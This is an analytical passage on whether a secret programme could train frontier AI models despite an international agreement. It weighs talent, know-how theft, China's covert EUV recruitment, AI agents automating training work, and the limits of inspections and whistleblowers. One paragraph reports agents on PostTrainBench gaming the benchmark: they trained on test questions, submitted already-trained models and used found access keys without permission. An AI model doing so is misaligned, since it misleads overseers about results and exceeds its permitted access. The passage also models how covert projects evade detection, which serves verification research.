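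Zegart and Johnston also argue that DeepSeek's researchers were more experienced than the press had suggested, but the evidence for this is weaker. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations and the median o1 author had 338, so the teams look broadly similar on this measure. However, the counts would be too high if they included papers by other people with the same names, and citations are a poor guide to whether someone can run a cluster.

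The Hoover Institution, where Zegart works, published an update in June 2026 that covers two more papers and 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 had only been at Chinese institutions, nearly the same share as before. In both years, 31 people had worked on every paper. A stable core helps because its members remember why the team made earlier choices and what went wrong.

DeepSeek also learned quickly. Its first large model had 67 billion parameters and a dataset of 2 trillion tokens, so one pass over the data would have taken about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the draft agreement's ban threshold. DeepSeek-V3 followed eleven months later. This is strong evidence that people from outside the established frontier companies can train such models. But DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already had its own AI cluster, and it could recruit openly from universities such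 as Peking and Tsinghua. A hidden group could recruit there too, but it would have to conceal what the job was.

AI researchers surveyed for *The Main Resource is the Human*, a 2023 report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, on the whole rated talent as a tighter constraint than computing power. The survey is now mainly of historical interest because it covered AI research in general, most of which needs far less compute than a frontier model, and because the largest training runs have since grown many times over.

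### What there is to pass on

Know-how can be anything from a remark to a large body of software. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American think tank RAND, examines how it could leak from AI companies. The report defines an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. This includes pretraining, post-training and ways to run finished models more cheaply or better, but not chips, raw data or model weights.

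They describe insights by six properties. Four affect how easily an insight leaks, and the last two, transferability and shelf life, affect how much it is worth to whoever gets it. The table applies them to a small insight and a large one. (The examples are illustrations and do not come from RAND.)

| Property | Meaning | Raising the upper clip limit in reinforcement learning | A company's whole training pipeline |
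|---|---|---|---|
| Size | how much there is to copy | one sentence | tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | who needs it for their work | a small team | many teams, each using a part |
| Medium | where it exists | a settings file, messages, memory | code, documents, people's habits |
| Observability | whether outsiders can detect it | almost invisible | partly visible in speed and cost |
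| Transferability | whether it works elsewhere | in most similar training | tied to the owner's chips and software |
| Shelf life | how long it stays valuable | until someone publishes or replaces it | years, if engineers maintain it |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop pointed out, for example, that the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

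A short insight can also reduce how much skill others need. The 2022 correction to the advice on model size and text, which earlier sections counted as a saving in compute, was to train a smaller model on more text. Cottier estimated that a model as good as GPT-3 then needed about 15 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. A model that size fits on far fewer chips, so a team needs less engineering to train it. He concluded that EleutherAI, which had stopped at 20 billion parameters, could probably match GPT-3 by December 2022 if it collected enough text.

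### Papers and code

Publication is the easiest way for know-how to reach outsiders, and the only one that requires no contact with anyone. Papers convey short insights well. Code conveys much of the rest, because it includes details that its developers would not think to mention. For example, in April 2021 researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere described how to combine several ways of splitting a model across thousands of chips, and released software, Megatron-LM, that did it. Cottier found that EleutherAI, Meta, the makers of BLOOM and the Israeli company AI21 all used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed extensively, so these four teams could avoid working out the same engineering separately.

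Publication has an effect only if someone pays attention. Google had at least as much talent and compute as DeepMind but paid less attention to larger language models, and it took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3, compared with DeepMind's seven. Cottier concluded that drawing attention to a result can spread a technology as much as publishing the method. Frontier models are now famous, so a hidden group would not be delayed by inattention and would start by looking for the best public recipe.

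The published methods a secret programme finds may be out of date. Companies tend to publish methods after they have benefited from them, and an agreement restricting research might stop them from publishing at all. But existing papers and code would remain on thousands of computers, and a group that only wanted to match an older model would not need newer ones.

### Hiring, and a secret chip-machine project

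Recruits bring the knowledge that papers omit, such as which warning signs matter and which published advice to ignore. A state can get these people most simply by giving the work to a company that already employs them. Cottier noted that governments had preferred to sponsor existing organisations, as French agencies did when they contributed about $3 million of compute to BLOOM. He also suggested that government jobs are less attractive to top AI researchers.

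States can also recruit in secret. The best recent example is a Chinese attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips. Such a machine produces light by firing lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, then focuses it with extremely precise mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML has mastered the technology, and it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

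Reuters revealed the project in *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), relying mainly on two unnamed people who knew about it. From 2019, China offered semiconductor experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Recruits to the EUV project included recently retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML. One was surprised to receive an identity card in a false name with his bonus. In the Shenzhen laboratory, he recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases.

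The ASML veterans worked alongside about 100 recent graduates, who took lithography components apart and put them back together. A camera filmed each desk, recording practical skill that might otherwise have stayed with one person. Anyone who reassembled a part successfully got a bonus. The team also used parts from older ASML machines and bought others through intermediaries.

By early 2025 it had a prototype that produced EUV light. Reuters' sources said copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. ASML built its first prototype in 2001 and needed almost two more decades to reach commercial chips.

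The prototype had not made a working chip. The team had tried to match the size of ASML's machines, but the prototype was many times larger. It was held back mainly by its optics, because the Chinese institutes had not equalled the mirrors that ASML buys from the German company Zeiss. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

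Others were less impressed. Jacobs, in *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, called the prototype a non-functional patchwork and noted that the know-how is spread among thousands of ASML's suppliers and research partners. Semafor, in *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025), expected the prototype to change little in the near term. James, in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (August 2026), still described a prototype that had made no chips.

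In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), experts interviewed in October doubted that China could develop a viable machine within a decade. They spoke after a start-up announced a separate EUV light source that performed far below commercial needs. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that China publicises such prototypes partly to persuade other countries to lift export restrictions. That motive fits the Shenzhen machine poorly, because China tried to hide it.

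The project's results match where its recruits came from. It hired people from ASML and can produce the light, but it did not have Zeiss's mirrors and is weakest in optics. A lack of specialists may be only part of the reason, since each mirror takes months to make and needs special equipment. An AI group that hired engineers from a leading company could have a similar gap in its data, because AI companies buy some of their expert-written material and task environments from outside firms. Engineers who had only used these might not know how to produce them.

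In other ways, recruitment should work better for AI. A new recruit needs no mirrors or vacuum chambers, and much of the software will be familiar because companies and outsiders use the same free libraries. Ten signing bonuses at the Chinese project's starting rates would cost between $4 million and $7 million, while 1,000 H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices. Leading AI companies pay some researchers far more than such a bonus, however. Approaching people also risks discovery. Two ASML employees told Reuters that Huawei's recruiters had been contacting them since at least 2020.

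### Theft

A group that can't hire the right people might try to steal what they know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to obtain an insight, including hacking, recruiting an insider and getting an employee to talk. They consulted 20 experts in AI research and security, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. The experts rated spying through people, and other routes that don't involve hacking, as highly feasible for attackers at every level of capability. These ratings are opinions about what attackers could do and don't measure how often anyone has succeeded.

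Insights are harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secure servers, but a training recipe exists in code, internal documents and the memories of everyone who worked on it. RAND's main remedy is to divide the information so that few people know all of it. Employees can also leak information by accident, for example by saying too much in a conference talk. A thief who takes the weights may also learn something about the methods behind them.

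A case at Google shows how much one employee can take. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at the company, with copying more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to the charges, he pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs. A jury convicted him in January 2026. There is no public evidence that anyone has trained a model with the files, but they covered the kind of cluster engineering that companies seldom publish.

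Courts may be little help once the knowledge has left the country. ASML won an $845 million judgment in 2019 against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. Reuters reports, citing court documents, that he filed for bankruptcy and still operates in Beijing with the Chinese government's support.

A rough calculation shows what stolen methods would be worth. RAND uses the same threefold annual fall in required compute as Scher and colleagues. If a company is m months ahead of the public, then getting all its methods would multiply a thief's usable compute by

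**3^(m/12)**

This gives a factor of 1.4 for a lead of four months, 1.7 for six months and 3 for a year. The formula assumes that an average rate of progress applies to secrets, and it leaves out gains that depend on private data or task environments.

Ordinary competence may bring a larger gain than stolen secrets. At the middle of the ranges estimated earlier, experienced teams do 1.8 times as much arithmetic on the same chips as inexperienced ones, and put a share of their computing 1.5 times as large into the training run they keep. Together these advantages amount to a factor of 2.7, more than a thief would gain from a six-month lead. A few experienced recruits wouldn't recover all of it, but they might help a group of novices more than the latest secrets would, and they could do so without sharing any confidential information.

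Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that stolen methods are valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use them. A hidden group has the chips and can download data, so of these three it would lack talent. Even with good engineers, the Soviet bomb team still had to repeat the Americans' calculations and experiments after it received Fuchs's description.

Theft helps novices less than skilled teams, although novices need it more. A skilled team can use a single stolen sentence because it already has the rest of the pipeline. Novices need the whole pipeline, which is far harder to steal unnoticed, and they would have to adapt it to different chips without help from the people who wrote it.

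The main exception is post-training. RAND's researchers point out that many methods for improving a finished model are cheap and fairly simple to apply, so a small team or even one person could use them on a model that anyone can download. They also note that a thief who can't use an insight could sell it or pass it on to someone who can. An inexperienced private group could trade stolen methods to a state programme with its own engineers, which would then have them without approaching anyone at the company.

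## Whether AI systems can replace experienced engineers

A group that can neither hire experienced people nor steal their methods could turn to AI agents. An agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files, run commands and read the results, so it can work for hours without further instructions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research. For a hidden group, a finer division is more useful: writing the code, running and watching the jobs, finding out why something has gone wrong, and choosing what to try next. Agents have improved at all four, but the evidence is much stronger for writing code than for choosing what to try.

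### Writing and tuning code

Anthropic's model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* quotes the company's view that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and is now about as good. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and its engineers know the software well enough to ask for the right thing and notice when they don't get it.

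Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code must be very slow if a 52-fold gain is possible. Solar Open's engineers started from standard public software and made it 1.8 times faster, which is closer to what a hidden group could expect.

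Outsiders can test a similar skill with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 in about a year. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code behind each record and asked them to match the next one. With pseudocode, a description and a short paper explaining the change, the best agent recovered about 46% of the time that people had saved. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. When the best agent had to start from code it had written for the previous task, it recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third.

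Newer agents do far better. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. They used about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200-hours. The better one reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

By August, the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a second trial, in which 18 models started from 3,290 steps without internet access. Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 2,726, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. For most models, the company made at least three attempts and continued only the most promising, so the scores are best cases. Two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day, which is 8% of the gap. Prime Intellect also mentions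 a rival test in which agents recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

### Post-training a small model

The speedrun starts with a working program. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents less help. Each agent got a small pretrained model, one H100 for ten hours, internet access and a test on which it had to improve the model's score. It had to find the data, write the training program and choose the settings itself. The benchmark combines four pretrained models with seven tests, which cover mathematics, science, programming, calling software tools, creative writing and health advice.

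| What produced the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| No post-training | 7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 with the TrainExplorer software | 39.0 |
| The developers' own post-training | 51.1 |

The last two agent scores come from *TrainExplorer* (November 2026), whose table omits the strongest hosted models, such as Fable 5. Part of every gain is superficial, because the pretrained models often fail only by answering in the wrong format. Showing them a few worked examples raises their average score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training.

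Agents do best on narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on the tool-calling test, while Google's own version scored 67%. Google was aiming for a model with many skills, so the comparison favours the agent. On contest mathematics, the models that GLM-5.2 trained averaged 11%, compared with 29% for the developers' versions. A secret group that wanted a general assistant would therefore do better to download one. Agents would be more useful for training a model in a specialised skill that no released model had.

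These jobs are also tiny. Ten hours on one H100 at 40% utilisation is about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one seven-thousandth of the level at which the draft agreement bans post-training. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI advertised in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with a larger job, post-training a smaller model, and had saved its researchers several weeks, but that the 81-page technical document on the models doesn't mention this.

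Rank and colleagues caught some agents cheating by training on the test questions, submitting a model that the developer had already post-trained, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The researchers used another language model to detect cheating and gave any run that cheated the untrained model's score. For a novice, an agent that trains on the test is another source of silent errors, because it produces an excellent score without improving the model.

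### Running jobs and finding faults

AI agents now fix most routine problems in small training jobs. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 started training on 203,000 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. It cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished. The testing software then failed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent identified the file and downloaded it. The trained model's programming score rose from 0 to 37%. The agent cost $4.62 to run, and renting the chip for ten hours costs up to about $30.

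Kirgis and colleagues tested longer projects by giving Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, $3,000 of model use and money to rent chips. The agents ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept crashing, the agent discovered that a system directory was missing and repaired the machines. The only technical obstacle the agents couldn't get past was a bug in the agent software, which the researchers fixed by hand. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

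Finding an error in the training method is harder, and models differ a lot in how well they do it. In the August speedrun, Kimi K3 handled one much as an experienced engineer would have. It tried an alternative optimiser and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the standard one. It then built a toy problem with a known answer and saw the same slow progress. The updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would have reduced the loss, because the program kept its record of past gradients in an out-of-date coordinate system. Fixing this lowered the loss to 3.57, which was still worse than the standard optimiser, so Kimi K3 dropped the idea.

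Weaker models made novices' mistakes, such as giving up on a whole family of methods after one bad run or treating their own crashes as proof that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs it had introduced itself. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly high estimate of the random variation between runs. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and most of the best results came from those runs.

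None of these experiments spread a single training run over hundreds of chips. Solar Open's storage fault, which took five organisations to diagnose, and SmolLM3's seed bug both occurred in runs of that size. A benchmark at that scale would be expensive. SmolLM3's main run alone would cost about $700,000 to $800,000 at Rank and colleagues' prices, while their whole set of 28 tasks costs up to $840 in chip rental. Kimi K3 also had a known good loss to compare with. An agent watching a new model for a month might have nothing comparable, and it would face the same difficulty as the Hugging Face engineers, but without their memory of earlier runs.

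AI systems are at least getting better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, found that Claude Mythos Preview could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. That success rate is good enough for drafting a program that somebody will test, but poor for deciding whether to restart a month-long run.

### Choosing what to try next

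In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents were good at engineering but not at research. The researchers who wrote the two original papers graded the agents' versions as if reviewing for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own first approaches, but dropped them after small, badly designed tests. One had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

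AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never changed their approach. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software gave much the same result. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders may have been biased, because they knew an AI had written the work and they had already answered the questions their own way. But the gap was wide enough that neither problem is likely to have changed the verdict.

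A hidden group would set its agents an easier problem, because it wants to copy a known kind of model and doesn't need original ideas or publishable results. Even the winning runs in the August speedrun used methods similar to published ones, which would be enough for copying a model. But the agents' habit of settling too early on a poor approach would hurt the group. That habit wastes a few days in a six-day project, but it could waste a month-long run on 1,000 H100s.

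Better software around the model can partly correct this habit. *TrainExplorer* gives an agent a library of more than 300 papers on post-training and lets it change only one part of the method at a time, much as Hugging Face did in its own tests. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 on PostTrainBench with ordinary agent software and 39.0 with this system, and it switched to a different training strategy 37.5% of the time, up from 9.5%. With the smallest pretrained model, removing the library cut the score from 37.8 to 32.5, and removing the one-change rule cut it to 34.2. A novice could use this system without understanding experiments, although somebody with that understanding had to design it.

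The AI companies' own figures on judgement are harder to interpret. Anthropic took records of research sessions, cut them off just before the researcher made a mistake, and asked its models for the next step. BeInCrypto reports that Mythos Preview chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5. The test included only cases where the researcher was about to make a mistake, so it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general.

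Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. OpenAI has reported that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human help. Once failed tasks are included, the agents must have completed fewer than half of all the tasks alone. Both companies measured their own systems, and their expert staff could set the tasks and step in. The figures are therefore better evidence that AI can speed up experts than that it can replace them.

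### What a novice gains

No trial seems to have compared novices training a large model with and without AI help. The nearest experiment is in biology, where Hong and co-authors (2026) ran a randomised trial with people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. The two groups did not differ significantly on the main measure, which was whether participants completed a series of laboratory tasks.

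This result transfers poorly to software. In a laboratory, the novice still has to do the work by hand, and a model can only give advice. An agent training an AI model can write the program, run it, read the error and try again, while the novice does little more than set the goal. The models tested were also about a year older than those in the August speedrun. But people with access to good advice don't always know how to use it, and that probably applies to software too.

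Harry Collins, whose study of laser builders was discussed earlier, and his co-author Thorne have argued that language models still cannot acquire collective knowledge. A plausible reason is that a model doesn't take part in the community that holds this knowledge and learns mostly from what its members wrote down. If this is right, an agent can learn the published methods of model training and still lack a sense of what good practitioners take seriously.

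One reply is that a model can learn from records of what experts do, even if the experts cannot explain it. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* tested this with mathematics tutoring. GPT-4o read conversations in which novice and expert tutors had answered the same mistakes by pupils, and wrote out the steps that the experts seemed to follow. In the final analysis of 456 people who had never taught mathematics, those given the model's steps came closer to the experts' standard than those given steps drawn from interviews with expert tutors. This is modest support, because the task was only to write short replies to schoolchildren. But the public logbooks of OPT and Marin also record expert behaviour, and agents can read them in full.

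Another reply is that models can practise. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a way to produce large numbers of post-training tasks, so that developers can train a model on attempts at them. The skill is then stored in the model's weights and does not depend on the software around it. Such practice could teach a model much of what an engineer learns from reading training logs. It would not teach the model what leading laboratories keep secret, and Collins and Thorne's argument still holds on that point.

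Relying on agents may also stop the novices from learning. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* argues that when a machine produces a result and no person understands how, people can check it but will struggle to teach or extend it. It cites a study in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well than those who learned it without. A hidden team in that position could get a working model from its agents, but nobody on the team could take over if the agents got stuck on a fault.

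### Assistants that nobody can withdraw

Most of the strongest models run on the developer's computers, and customers send them requests. The developer can monitor those requests, close an account or withdraw the model. A group that used one of these models as an agent to run its cluster would send training code and error logs to a company that might recognise them. The group could hide small programming questions among millions of similar ones, but the more of the project it handed over, the easier the project would be to notice.

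An open-weight model has none of these drawbacks because it runs on the group's own chips without contacting anyone, and no developer or government can recall the copies. Such models lag some months behind the best hosted ones, but they are already useful on tests of training work.

| Model | Access | PostTrainBench score | Share of the speedrun gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | hosted | – | 82% |
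| Claude Opus 4.8 | hosted | 32.9 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | hosted | 36.2 | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 32.0 | 46% (52% with Prime Intellect's agent software) |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 31.7 (39.0 with *TrainExplorer*) | 20% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open-weight | – | 12% |

The two tests rank the models differently, so neither precisely measures how much help a group would get. Fable 5's lead in the speedrun is large, though, and a group that had to avoid hosted models would lose that advantage. Good agent software makes up part of the difference and is as easy to copy as the weights.

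Running an assistant also takes chips away from training. An open model the size of Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes in an 8-bit format, which fills the memory of 13 H100s. That is a small share of a 1,000-chip cluster, but a group with sixteen chips would have at most three left for training while the assistant was running. It would need a smaller model or a second set of machines.

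Leaving out differences in recipe, the earlier estimates put the gap between novices and experts at a factor of about 2.7 in the middle case and about 10 in the worst. **If an open-weight assistant closed half of this gap on a logarithmic scale, the factor would fall to about 1.6 in the middle case and about 3 in the worst.** Half is a guess based loosely on Kimi K3's result in the speedrun, and it may be too high for a cluster of 1,000 chips, because nobody has published a test of agents at that scale.

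The guess will also go out of date. Even if an agreement stopped developers from releasing better models, it could not remove those already on other people's computers. A hidden group would therefore have at least the best open-weight model released before the agreement took effect, and could keep improving the software around it.

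## What secrecy and limits on research would change

Nearly all the outsiders known to have matched frontier results worked in the open, with help that a secret programme would have to give up. Such a programme would therefore probably be slower than their record suggests. No study seems to have compared equally good teams working openly and in secret, so how much slower it would be is a matter of judgement.

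### Engineering without outside help

Secrecy makes recruitment harder. A hidden group can approach only people it expects to keep quiet, and good engineers may refuse a job they can never mention to a later employer. A government project will normally also vet its staff, which can take months per person, and some of the people it most wants will fail.

Security rules may also stop colleagues from discussing their work with each other, as they did in the Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes. This matters in AI because faults often involve more than one speciality. For example, SmolLM3's engineers traced its poor scores to the training software by ruling out the data and the architecture. People who knew only their own part of the project could not have done this as quickly. A team of ten in one room doesn't need such rules, so this problem mostly affects large programmes.

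Small teams lose more when they cannot get outside help with faults such as the one in Solar Open's storage. But outside advice is not always good, as the Marin team found when it posted its loss curve. The remedy that worked was already in published papers, which a secret team can read just as easily.

A group that copies an open model can also check its progress against the original's records. Checking progress is harder when the group tries something nobody has published. The DAPO team, for example, might have accepted its first score as the best the method could do if DeepSeek had not reported a higher one.

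### The risk of exposure

A programme can make up for some of these losses by hiring more specialists, but each one is also a possible informant. Suppose every member has the same chance, p, of exposing the project in any one year, and that the members act independently. The chance that at least one of n members exposes it within t years is

**1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)**

The figures below use a rate of 1% a year, which is invented.

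| Members | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 45% | 63% |
| 30 | 26% | 60% | 78% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |

The risk depends only on n × t, the total person-years spent on the project. Twenty people working for three years run the same risk as sixty people working for one. Adding staff therefore increases the risk if it speeds up the work less than proportionally, as is common in engineering.

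A few experienced people could reduce the risk of exposure. If five of them joined twenty novices and cut the project from three years to eighteen months, the total work would fall from 60 person-years to 37.5, and the risk from 45% to 31%. But recruiting them could cancel the gain. If the group had to approach fifty people to get five, and each of the 45 who refused had a 1% chance of reporting the project, the overall risk would be 56%.

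Both assumptions are weak. If each person has a 0.1% chance of informing in a year, a project with 200 people has only an 18% chance of exposure that year, while at 5% a project with 20 people has a 64% chance. The true rate would depend on the rewards for informing, the punishment for being caught and how strongly the staff believed in the project.

Members of one project also share managers, loyalties and fears, so they don't act independently. Suppose that in nine projects out of ten nobody would ever talk, and that in the tenth each member has a 10% chance of talking each year. The average rate is still 1%, but the chance that a 200-person project is exposed in a year falls from 87% to 10%. When members share circumstances in this way, the simple formula overstates the risk of exposure, especially for a large project.

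The known cases don't establish how often secret projects are exposed. China's EUV project had over 100 staff, and two people told Reuters about it, but only after the prototype was working. Los Alamos, with thousands of staff, was hidden from the public but not from Soviet intelligence. DeepMind kept Gopher quiet for a year, but its employees had little reason to expose it. The record also leaves out projects that nobody exposed.

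### What inspectors can learn from people

Inspectors would need human sources because small research projects are hard to find by looking for chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft agreement lets anyone hold 16 H100-equivalents without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, and expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best against covert projects.

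In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) also judged whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, while most of the technical methods they reviewed needed years of development. These judgements are informal and rely on precedents from other fields. Scher works at the institute that drafted the agreement.

The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that forbids them to report a violation, and offer asylum to them and their families. Scher suggests paying them as well. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. A secret AI project might never pay a penalty, so governments would probably have to fund the rewards.

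An informant also has to be believed. *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions*, a blog post about AI companies making rapid progress in secret, suggests that outsiders would be convinced by a large volume of internal correspondence, or by internal papers that confirm the breakthrough.

Interviews can reveal a violation even if no employee wants to inform. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that employees may give one away by accident, and that inspectors could protect unrelated secrets by keeping to an agreed range of questions. Under the draft, the United States and China would conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government could supervise them to prevent misconduct. This means that a government running a secret project could have its officials watch the researcher being interviewed about it.

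Inspectors could manage the interviews if they concentrated on the leading companies, which Scher and colleagues estimate have about 5,000 technical staff. Fifty interviewers, each seeing two people a week, could talk to all of them in a year. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. However, a group that only wants to copy an older model doesn't need anyone of that calibre and could recruit from the wider field. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and interviewing all of them every year at the same rate would take 700 interviewers.

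Scher also proposes research into lie detection, although he notes that scientists have not shown polygraphs to be reliable for screening. Even a much better test that wrongly flagged only 5% of honest people would put 250 out of 5,000 innocent researchers under suspicion.

Intelligence agencies don't need the suspect's cooperation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours national agencies over an international one, because national agencies have decades of experience and authorising an international body to spy would be a new risk for states. States with weak agencies could rely on stronger ones. But Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, since chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint.

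The draft allows tips to be followed up with challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 of these a year, but the agreement's Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. The council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but Scher notes that no state has ever requested one.

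AI agents could weaken all these methods, because every job an agent takes over removes a possible witness. If agents let a team shrink from 20 people to 5, the risk of exposure in the table falls from 18% to 5% a year. Scher expects that once AI systems are good enough at AI research, a covert project will need computing power but few or no experts.

### The draft agreement's limits on research

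Besides helping inspectors find a secret programme, the draft is meant to keep the methods it would need from improving. It would restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. Officials would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Nobody in a member country could fund, host, teach or publish banned research, or help with it abroad. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

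Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for limiting research. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would have to fall at the same rate to provide the same protection. After three years the cap would be below one chip, and inspectors would have to start monitoring ordinary computers. A single invention could also suddenly reduce the compute needed, and an approach to AI unlike today's might need few chips from the start.

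Scher guesses informally that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. If progress slowed in proportion, the compute needed for a given ability would fall over ten years by about a tenth with effort at 1%, and threefold with effort at 10%. At today's assumed pace, it would fall about 59,000-fold. Progress would probably slow less than effort, since the remaining researchers could work on the most promising ideas. Even so, the ban could matter more than any shortage of engineers, because it would stop a small cluster from becoming more powerful every year.

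The ban would also cut off published fixes like the DAPO team's, which helped others copy DeepSeek's method. This would mainly hinder groups trying to go beyond the public recipes.

Deciding what to ban would be difficult. A better way to choose training data for a medical model might work just as well for a general one, and Scher concedes that it is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to. Officials would ban some harmless research and allow some dangerous research. They would have to check data as well as algorithms, and the methods for verifying which data went into a model are not ready.

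The restrictions on teaching and publishing raise a separate objection about scientific freedom. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether this doctrine was constitutional. Restrictions on AI research would affect far more people and commercial uses.

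Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate science. Scher and colleagues reply that unrestricted development is a greater threat to freedom, because it could leave perhaps ten people or fewer in control of superintelligence. Only people who already think superintelligence is realistic will find that reply persuasive.

### Researchers who move abroad

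A ban would also leave many skilled people without their usual work, and some might move to countries outside the agreement. MIRI worries that even a few of them could give a foreign programme disproportionate help. The evidence from model training supports this, since one or two people who know what a healthy training run looks like could help a group of novices a lot.

The draft's ban on helping with prohibited research would apply to citizens of member states wherever they live, and MIRI says they should know they risk arrest even if they move. It would also have governments discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to non-member states. These measures would be hard to enforce against someone who never returned, and would restrict people who had done nothing wrong.

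Paying researchers to stay may be more effective. MIRI proposes funding jobs in safer research, which would also make the researchers more expensive for other countries to hire. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each would cost $2.5 billion a year, which governments could easily afford. However, money would not keep researchers who wanted to leave because they believed in the banned work.

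### The secret project in Plan A

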